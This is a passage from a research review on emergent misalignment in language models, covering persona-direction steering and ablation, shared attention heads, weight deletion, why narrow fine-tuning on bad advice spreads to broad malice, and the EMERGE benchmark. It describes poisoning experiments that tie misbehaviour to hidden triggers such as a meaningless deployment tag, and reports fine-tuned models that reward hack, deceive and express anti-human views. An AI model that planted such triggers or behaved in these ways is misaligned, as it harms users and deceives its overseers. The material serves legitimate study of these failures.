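Intervening against a persona direction can make misalignment worse. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, 24.2% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Steering the model away from the persona direction during training raised this to an average of 49.7% over three training runs. Steering along random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

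Their explanation is that the training compensated for the push. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bad medical advice is easiest to produce when the persona is at level 5, and the model starts at 0. If steering subtracts 3 during training, the weights have to supply 8 to reach 5, and the persona is at 8 once the steering stops. If steering adds 3, the weights need to supply only 2. Projection holds the level at 0 whatever the weights supply, so training can't reduce the loss by raising it. This example shows how two interventions that both oppose the persona could have opposite effects.

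This result supports a causal role for the persona, though it also makes a simple remedy less likely. If the direction merely accompanied misalignment, pushing against it during training shouldn't double the misalignment, especially since random directions have no such effect. But the experiment used full fine-tuning and openly harmful data, so the compensation may not occur in other settings.

### Adding it to an untouched model

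Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning. At each layer, the added vector's length was a fraction of the typical activation's length.

| Size of push | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
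| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At the largest of these doses, the model was more misaligned than the one fine-tuned on financial advice, and 98% of its answers were still coherent. At a dose of 50%, nearly all of its answers were incoherent.

Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction from one fine-tuned Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it can't depend on anything specific to the first model's fine-tuning.

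Adding a direction is the easiest of the four tests to pass. Nadaf built the direction from descriptions of a harmful speaker, so it's not very surprising that it produced harmful answers. OpenAI's toxic persona latent did the same in GPT-4o, as did about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected in open models. These results show that such a structure can produce broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning uses it, so the removal experiments are stronger evidence.

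Injection also shifts activations on every prompt, whereas the shift from fine-tuning has to generalize to prompts unlike the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and reports moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on general test prompts, with random vectors as a control. A shared cause would require such overlap, but this evidence is only correlational.

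### Removing it after training

If the persona structure carries the misalignment, removing it from a finished model should also reduce the misalignment, and it partly does. Nadaf projected the subspace out of a misaligned model while it was answering, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. With a random subspace projected out instead, the rate was 28.2%. Drake and Eberstadt got a larger reduction, from 21.4% to 9.8%, in a model trained on bad medical advice.

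At least two things could explain why removal works so much better during training. The model may develop several ways of producing misaligned answers as training proceeds, or removing the subspace at three layers may be too weak to undo what the model has learned. Nadaf's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The evidence that the structure helps misalignment form is stronger than the evidence that finished models still depend on it.

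The effect of ablation also depends on which direction is removed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, on bad medical advice. Ablating the misalignment direction found in that model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Instead ablating a direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so removing the second wasn't simply the opposite of removing the first, and the cause of the increase is unclear.

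Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that ablating a direction derived from code didn't correct their medical model. A direction that causes misalignment after one kind of training may therefore have little effect, or even help, after another. This limits how far Nadaf's result extends, because Nadaf tested removal with financial and sports advice. Nadaf included code among the four fields used for extraction but never tried the projection on a model learning insecure code.

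### Three attention heads in common

Some part of the network has to produce the directions that describe what a model represents. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for these parts among attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on bad medical advice, another on reckless financial tips and a third on dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

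For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They replaced one head's output in the original model with the same head's output in the fine-tuned copy, and measured how far this moved the activations at a later layer toward the misalignment direction. They repeated this for 368 heads and kept the five that moved them furthest for each copy. Three heads, two in one layer and one in a slightly earlier layer, were in the top five for all three copies.

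Three random lists of five from 368 heads would almost never have even one head in common. But all three copies started from the same model, so a head that influences the later layer strongly might rank high after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a model trained on good medical advice would help check this.

To test whether the heads affect behavior, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs while the copy wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

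| Narrow training | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads did better than all ten random sets in every copy, and the answers didn't become less coherent. A few heads therefore account for much of the misalignment in the finance and sports models, but less than half of it in the medical model.

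This test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The results are quite uncertain, particularly for the medical model, where the advantage over random heads could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points. The test also replaced all five heads in each copy, including two that weren't common to all three, so the reductions can't be attributed to the shared heads alone.

Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads separately by moving their outputs from one fine-tuned copy to another. On average, a donor's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to have similar effects in all three models. But this test measured the probabilities of answers generated by the medical model, not what the models would write themselves.

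Putting the heads into the original model gave less conclusive results. Swapping in all five heads from a fine-tuned copy moved the original's activations part of the way to that copy's position along the misalignment direction. The reported averages were about 22% of the way for the medical copy, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The researchers didn't report whether the original model then gave misaligned answers, so the evidence for the heads' role still comes mainly from a small removal test.

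### From activations to weights

A full causal account should also explain which weight changes matter. Misalignment can emerge without the trained matrices learning to write along the persona directions. When Nadaf filtered the gradient during training to prevent this, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter.

The gradient filter and the activation projection may have produced different results because they block different things. The original weights can already write along the persona directions. Training can change an earlier layer's output so that those weights write more of the persona, and the gradient filter doesn't prevent this. Projecting the activations removes the persona component regardless of which weights produced it. This explanation is plausible, but Nadaf didn't demonstrate it, and the two experiments also trained different sets of matrices.

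The same indirectness would explain why editing the weights afterwards didn't reduce broad misalignment. In three published misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change lay directly along the persona directions, and the edit subtracted that part.

Nadaf cites a 2025 paper in which Arturi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks updates overlapping low-dimensional subspaces of the weights. This overlap is some evidence that shared structure causes the spread, but copies of one model trained on similarly formatted data might change in similar ways for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

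Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide a causal test at the level of individual weights. They first studied how models comply with harmful requests, using answers from jailbroken models. For each weight w, they estimated how much the loss on those answers would change if they set the weight to zero:

$$\Delta L \approx -\,w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

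For example, deleting a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.05 would raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.01, so that weight helps produce the answer. The researchers deleted the weights whose removal would raise this loss the most, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers even under strong jailbreaks. The weights were largely shared across kinds of harm. For instance, deleting those found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, although the researchers had excluded training prompts that belonged to both categories. Deleting random weights of similar size had no comparable effect.

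After the deletion, the models kept most of their general abilities and could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. But they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions on neighboring topics, including some about personal finance, much as models over-refuse after safety training. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, so the deletion had disrupted how the models produce harmful text without erasing the knowledge behind it.

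Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They used answers from models with narrow harmful training to choose the weights, and deleted those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it. This reduced broad misalignment after training on bad medical, sports and financial advice, though the models still learned the advice. Deleting weights chosen using one field usually reduced misalignment from training on the others too.

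Deleting random weights didn't reduce emergent misalignment, and neither did deleting the weights used to comply with harmful requests. A model therefore seems to use different weights when it answers a request for malware than when it behaves maliciously after narrow training. This fits the earlier finding that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Within each of these two behaviors, though, many topics share the same weights.

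These deletions show that the spread depends on the selected weights, but not that those weights are enough to cause it. When the researchers kept only the selected weights and deleted the rest, the model stopped working altogether, as any model would. The deletions still support the claim that removing something shared prevents the spread, and in several models they did so without blocking the narrow behavior. The experiments don't show how these weights relate to the persona directions or the attention heads, because each used its own models and its own way of choosing what to remove.

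## Why does training take the shared route when a narrow change would fit the data?

A model that gives bad advice only about medicine and a model that behaves badly on every subject can fit a dataset of bad medical advice equally well, because the loss covers only the training examples. Shared structure makes the broad change possible, but it doesn't explain why training so often produces it.

Training can also produce the narrow change. The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used let a model learn bad financial advice while preventing most of the spread to unrelated behaviors. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a suitable prompt in the training data lets a model learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

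### The cost of a narrow change

A narrow change requires the model to learn both the new behavior and when to apply it, while a broad change requires only the behavior.

Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is a weighted sum of two features. A general feature, with strength 2, is present whenever the model answers a user. A medical feature, with strength 1, is present only when the question is about medicine. Every training example is medical and calls for a total of 1, so any weights that satisfy

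$$2\,w_{\text{general}} + w_{\text{medical}} = 1$$

fit the data exactly. The cost of a change here is the sum of the squared weights.

| Change | General weight | Medical weight | Bad advice on medical prompts | Bad advice on other prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Broad | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cheapest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The narrow change has a sum of squared weights five times as large as the smallest in the table. Plain gradient descent reaches the smallest one without an explicit penalty on weight size. If both weights start at zero, each step changes them in proportion to the features' strengths, 2 to 1, and the features' combined contribution reaches 1 when the weights are 0.4 for the general feature and 0.2 for the narrow one. The model then shows 80% of the new behavior on every other subject. These numbers are invented,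 but the stronger the general feature is, the more of the change spreads.

Adding good answers to non-medical questions to the training data would change the outcome, because they require the general weight to be 0, which leaves only the narrow change. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that mixing ordinary helpful chat with insecure code confined the misalignment to prompts that looked like coding. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

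There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning often produces the same shift whatever the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA matrices in a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. They compared the vectors the matrices added when the model read a training example with those added when it read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, and adding a single fixed vector had much the same effect as the fine-tuning. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports recovering fine-tuned behavior with one steering vector.

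But a condition can sometimes be easy to learn. In another task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger was present, and a fixed vector learned this almost perfectly too. Wang, Engels and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it makes the model choose the risky option only if the trigger is among them. A narrow change may therefore be easy to learn if the model can already detect the condition through attention.

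*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to explain why learners favor simple solutions. A learner biased toward short descriptions won't adopt a rule that varies with context until it has enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added length. Pretraining shortens the description of some complex solutions because the model has already learned much of their structure, so selecting an existing persona would add little length. This explanation is plausible, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that such explanations lack a proof connecting the simplicity of an individual model to how well it generalizes.

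### The search for a narrower solution

If the narrow solution exists, a different path through training might reach it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate (the step size) during training, and some of their schedules repeatedly raised and lowered it. Larger steps can move a model out of one solution and into another.

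If one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another, a large gap in alignment would suggest that it had found a narrower solution. Among such pairs of runs, the largest gap on 24 test questions was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 general questions or 320 harmful ones, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points, so the larger gap was probably noise. In general, the better a run fitted the financial advice, the worse its alignment.

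Zhang and colleagues caution that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. The regression also suggests that searching over schedules is unlikely to work, because a new schedule adds no examples in which the model should behave well.

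### Inference or residue?

The efficiency argument explains why a change is broad, but not why it makes the model malicious rather than, for example, long-winded. There are two main explanations for the malice.

On the inference account, the model treats training data as evidence about who wrote it, as in the persona selection model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. The inference account could explain this, since knowingly giving wrong answers is evidence of a dishonest author.

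On the residue account, the broad change is a by-product because some directions that serve the narrow task also govern other behavior. This explanation doesn't involve the model's character.

Nadaf identifies three points on which the accounts disagree:

1. whether the link between the narrow task and broad misalignment exists before training
2. whether the spread survives when researchers remove one particular subspace
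3. whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects strengthens or weakens the effect

The removal and injection experiments seem to be weaker evidence for the inference account than Nadaf takes them to be. The residue account also requires directions that already control other behavior, and those directions could all lie in the subspace that Nadaf removed.

Nadaf found no flat direction in the persona subspace, where the model's original loss curved about seven times as sharply as in a random subspace. This goes against the strongest form of the inference account, which predicts that the original loss is nearly flat along the persona directions, so the persona could change with little effect on the loss. The result is compatible with the argument that training favors strong features, where a small change in the weights has a large effect.

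### The same code with a different intent

If the model infers something about the code's author, training on the insecure-code dataset should cause more misalignment than training on the educational version, which differs only in the user's stated purpose.

Nadaf measured this push before any training had taken place. For each of a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and defined the margin as

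$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer})$$

The dot product of this margin's gradient with the first training step predicts how far that step will move the model toward the misaligned answer.

The insecure version pushed harder on 69% of the groups of questions, which is very unlikely to be chance. But its lead was small, and the two versions' pushes were almost perfectly correlated across the groups. A scrambled dataset that kept the insecure code's tokens but broke the connection between requests and replies had a cosine similarity of 0.032, so it pushed harder than insecure code and even than harmless chat. Neither scrambled code nor harmless chat is good evidence of a malicious author, so most of the initial push looks like residue.

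The first step also predicted which groups of questions would move most over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. Much of this correlation arises because some questions move easily under any training. The models' actual answers didn't show the expected order, although GPT-4o's did. Larger models may be better at inferring intent, but Nadaf studied only one model, so this is a guess.

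Other evidence about framing is also mixed. Nadaf found that a prompt that made the bad behavior unsurprising weakened the first push, while a scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. This fits the inference account, because the prompt gives the model another explanation for the behavior. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after training with such a prompt, other prompts with a similar form could trigger misalignment even if they meant the opposite. A model that had only drawn a sensible conclusion about the author's motives shouldn't become misaligned in response to those prompts.

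### One budget of bad data, four subjects

Someone who gives bad advice about medicine may be ignorant of medicine. If the same person also gives reckless advice about money and sport and writes insecure code, a general disposition becomes a more likely explanation. The inference account therefore predicts that a fixed amount of bad data causes more broad harm when it covers more subjects. Nadaf reads the residue account as predicting no such increase.

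Nadaf trained a model on about 230,000 tokens of bad data divided among four subjects, which raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 on average. Training a separate LoRA adapter on each subject's share of the data and adding the four together raised it by 115.6. Training a model on the same amount of harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115.2. So the mixture of bad data raised it by about 13 more than either alternative, or a tenth of the total.

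This result depends on the measure. Aligned answers also became more probable, by 83.9 after training on the mixture and by 62.1 with the combined adapters. On the full margin, which subtracts this rise, the mixture scores about 9 lower than the combined adapters but still about 6 higher than the harmless mixture.

A judge model's ratings don't settle whether training on more subjects causes more misalignment. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one subject, but a gap that size could easily be chance. A model trained on just code and finance reached 41.0%. The clearest contrast is with the model trained on the harmless mixture, which gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, so variety alone doesn't cause misalignment.

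Even a clean result might not have separated the two accounts. Suppose the regression above has four subjects, each with its own feature of strength 1. The general feature helps with all four subjects, while each subject's feature helps only with its own. In the smallest-norm solution, the share of the change that spreads to other prompts rises from 80% to 94%. This calculation, which is not Nadaf's, gives the result that the inference account predicts, but it involves no inference about an author.

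### When clean data makes poison stronger

If training favors whichever feature explains the data most simply, the rest of the dataset should affect what the model learns from a given example. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits the stated criterion for a task instead of doing the task well. Each "poisoned" example had a system prompt saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary assistant prompt and used the original model's answers to similar tasks. Every training set had 970 examples.

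| Training data | Misaligned answers under the grading-script prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% |

The mixture contained about 194 poisoned examples instead of 970, yet it produced more than twice as much misalignment. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the same model gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. These rates are the highest each run reached during training, so they are probably a little inflated, but all the runs are compared the same way.

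The rate depended on the kind of clean data. When the team replaced the clean examples with general instructions, the rate was 9.7%. With math problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with the poisoned data alone.

The effect also occurs with behaviors other than misalignment. In another experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for more steps on the original 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect.

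Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression much like the earlier one. Its two features are the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (such as the name Michael). With only poisoned data, the two always occur together. The task feature is much stronger, so the easiest solution is to link the trait to the task. Ordinary chat questions don't involve that task, so the trait hardly shows there. Clean examples have the task without the trait, which rules out this solution and leaves the trigger as the feature that predicts the trait.

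The share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. Because the trigger is the weaker feature, c is much larger than a. The table applies the formula to 5,000 poisoned examples, with the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

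| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely similar (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

Activation measurements in the German-speaking models are consistent with this explanation. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved about 100 units along a German direction when the user was named Michael and 51 units for other names. In the model trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units for Michael and very little for other names.

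The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In a version of the bird-name experiment, plain gradient descent gave the model a slight 19th-century persona that didn't depend on the trigger. AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, tied the persona to the trigger. The medical regression suggests a possible reason. If rescaling made both weights move by equal amounts, the weaker feature would account for a third of the change instead of a fifth. But the models trained with plain gradient descent may also have just learned too little.

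The formula implies that poisoned data alone, in any amount, should have almost no effect under the trigger, but two results don't fit. Training on 50,000 poisoned lists was enough to teach a Gemma model to answer Michael in German. A model trained only on risky financial advice, with a system prompt in every example calling the assistant malicious and evil, gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time under that prompt and 11.3% without it. A prompt like that may be a much stronger feature than a name.

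In a related test, Clarke and colleagues marked 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with a meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", and added 30,000 clean examples without it. The model gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. The tag's wording doesn't imply a malicious author, so the contrast with the clean data was enough to make the misalignment depend on the tag. But the contrast can't explain why bad financial advice led to general malice, which the inference account still explains more specifically.

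## Is there one shared cause, several, or a measurement artifact?

If narrow training makes a model malicious by moving one internal variable, the changes in its behavior should follow a recognizable pattern. Let s be how far training moves the variable, and let w be how strongly a behavior b depends on it. For small shifts, the behavior changes by about

$$\Delta_b \approx w_b \, s$$

If a single shared variable causes the shifts, the training topic affects only how far that variable moves. For example, if training on bad medical advice makes a model 20 percentage points more deceptive and 10 points more abusive, then insecure code that moves the variable half as far should make it 10 points more deceptive and 5 points more abusive, keeping the ratio at 2 to 1. With two variables, the ratio could change from topic to topic. Even with a single cause, the ratio would stay only roughly constant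 because rates can't exceed 100%, and how strongly each behavior responds to the variable may differ between models.

### Eight behaviors and thirteen datasets

Testing this requires measuring several behaviors separately. Domingues and colleagues did so with EMERGE, a benchmark from November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong math answers and incorrect advice in several fields. They tested all 104 resulting models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviors: deception, discrimination, sycophancy, hallucination (inventing facts), abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). When testing each model, they left out items on the subject of its training data.

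They express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if deception rises from 40% to 70%, the shift is 0.5, because the 30-point rise is half of the 60 points that remained. The harmful datasets with matched controls produced an average shift of 0.233 across all behaviors. The controls, which used good answers and in nearly every case the same prompts, averaged −0.023. The table gives each model's average over the 13 harmful datasets.

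| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Anti-human sentiment | Abusive content | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.462 | 0.644 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.311 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.178 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.173 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.162 | −5.9 |
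| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.191 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.046 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Some behaviors shift in similar proportions across models. In six of the seven models that changed noticeably, abusive content shifted 0.6 to 0.9 times as much as anti-human sentiment. Deception shifted 1.3 to 6.4 times as much. Part of that range comes from adjusting for how much each score could still rise, because the models already scored as deceptive 40% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. Without that adjustment, the ratios still range from 0.6 to 1.9. A single cause allows for differences between models, but it doesn't explain why deception varies so much more than abuse.

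Comparing datasets is a more direct test, since the same eight models were fine-tuned on each one. If there were one cause, the same behavior should shift most whatever the training topic. Deception shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets, which is more agreement than we would expect from unrelated causes but less than we would expect from a single cause.

Domingues and colleagues also asked the eight questions that most studies use and compared the resulting misalignment rate with the full profile of behaviors. The rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the shift, but left 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong math answers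 both averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, yet the insecure code had shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the math answers had shifted deception by 0.31.

### How many dimensions do the shifts have?

An appendix to the EMERGE paper estimates how many independent ways the eight behaviors vary. It uses the participation ratio,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the amount of variance along one independent axis. D is 1 if a single axis holds all the variance and 8 if eight axes hold equal amounts. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the behavior labels. One axis, on which all eight behaviors rise together, accounts for 77.5% of the variance. A second, mostly deception, accounts for 9.8%, and a third, mostly CBRN, for 4.1%.

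The 1.63 reflects how the eight models differ after the same training, because the researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile before the calculation, which removed the differences between training topics. It means that a model that becomes unusually abusive after a given dataset also tends to become unusually anti-human and discriminatory. It doesn't show that medical advice and insecure code change behavior in the same proportions, so it isn't strong evidence for one dominant cause.

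All eight behaviors could rise and fall together across models without a shared variable, even if each had its own cause. This would happen if the same training settings change some models more than others, and Ministral did shift a lot on almost every behavior while Qwen3.8 shifted on none. A better test would train one model on many topics and compute the same ratio across the topics.

The two newest models changed least, possibly because they resist misalignment. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's architecture could also explain its small change. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention to move information between tokens. The other 48 use a state-space mechanism, which carries information forward in a running summary, and the LoRA matrices didn't modify this mechanism. LoRA may therefore have had less effect on Qwen3.8 than on the other models, although the training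 converged and the added matrices were active during testing.

Results on the trained behaviors support this explanation. Two of the datasets directly teach a behavior that EMERGE measures. After training on invented facts, six of the models shifted on hallucination by 0.48 to 0.995, but Gemma-4 shifted by 0.010 and Qwen3.8 by 0.000. On sycophancy, Gemma-4 shifted by 0.053 and Qwen3.8 by −0.001. These checks are rough because they used only 23 and 71 questions, all on subjects missing from the training data. Still, if a model barely picks up the behavior it was trained on, the absence of side effects is weak evidence that it would resist them.

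### Do different datasets use different directions?

Li and colleagues argue more directly against a single cause. They measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. These correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate.

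If training had simply switched the model to an evil persona, they reason, the harm shouldn't depend on distance. They tested this by using a system prompt to tell models to be evil. The correlation between harm and distance averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from +0.69 in a Gemma model to −0.66 in Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model had almost the same correlation, −0.65, so a persona in a prompt can evidently produce the same pattern as fine-tuning in at least one model.

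Their results on data format are harder to reconcile with one cause. They rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. For example, they turned a false claim about who may donate blood into a function that checks eligibility. Rewriting advice as code reduced misalignment and rewriting code as advice increased it, with an average difference of 52.5%. The misalignment directions also changed. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, 0.46 between those from medical advice and the same advice written as code, and −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

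Defenders of a shared cause can reply that format affects when the variable becomes active, not which variable it is. In other experiments, misalignment can depend on a tag, a fishing trip or a request for Python. In the original Qwen model, Nadaf's persona subspace for code also overlapped heavily with those for medicine, finance and sports, so the shared structure is available to a model learning insecure code. The directions Li and colleagues extracted might also partly encode the format of the answers. But this reply doesn't easily explain why ablating the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. Most likely, datasets of ordinary advice work mostly through one shared cause, while code works through a partly different one. Refusal is similar in that several directions contribute to one decision.

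### How much depends on the measurement?

Before comparing causes, researchers need to know how much of the effect comes from how they score it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cutoffs in *Position* (June 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field. For one model, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the share was 26.9% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned.

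The cutoff matters so much because judge models often give round-number scores. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as the original team did, gave 32.7% under either rule. With the same cutoff, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate for one set of answers from 3.7% to 8.0%, so differences of a few percentage points between studies with different judges mean very little.

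Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and music and the other of correct answers that mention excrement. Among coherent answers to the usual questions, 5.9% and 4.5% counted as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% they cite from another team's model trained on insecure code. They argue that researchers should use such rates as a baseline for the effects of harmful training.

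That is sensible, but the baseline may itself be an instance of the same effect. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment direction from training on unpopular tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. Someone who praises out-of-tune recorder solos might seem contrary in general, and a model could generalize from that. Fine-tuning on EMERGE's controls, which were normal good answers, produced almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone isn't enough to cause one, and the strangeness of the data may be the main factor.

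Another problem is what the judge counts. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, separate three things that a model might do after training on risky financial advice:

- give risky advice when someone asks about money
- bring up risky investments when someone asks an open question, such as what it wishes for
- express hostility to humans on any subject

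The usual judge counts answers as misaligned even when they aren't clearly emergent misalignment. When Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, the judge marked answers as misaligned because they drifted into fiction or were written as database queries. A revised judge, given information about what the training data contained, gave lower rates, with only traces of misalignment left from the finance and fiction datasets. Orgad and colleagues address the same problem by having a model check whether each answer concerns the field of the training data. For example, one of the eight standard questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on bad financial advice will naturally answer it badly.

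One of the original study's researchers replied to Hao and Andrews that the judge had been tuned for GPT-4o and checked by hand. On this view, reporting 15% instead of 5% matters a lot when comparing models, but less when asking only whether the effect exists. The EMERGE results support that distinction. The same judges scored the harmful datasets and their controls, and only the harmful datasets produced a substantial average shift. Both judges ranked the eight models in the same order, and across 15 combinations of cutoffs, only neighboring models swapped places. Measurement choices can therefore account for much of the disagreement about the size of the effect, but not for its existence.

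### Realignment and the length of answers

The training data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned. In the second, as few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment and seemed to make the model immune, since it stayed aligned when the risky advice returned.

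The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the safe phase may just have involved more training, although the team didn't test this explanation.

They also looked for a sign inside the model that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. That work reported a sudden turn in the path that the LoRA weights follow during training. To detect it, Rao and colleagues compared the weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

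$$\cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\right)$$

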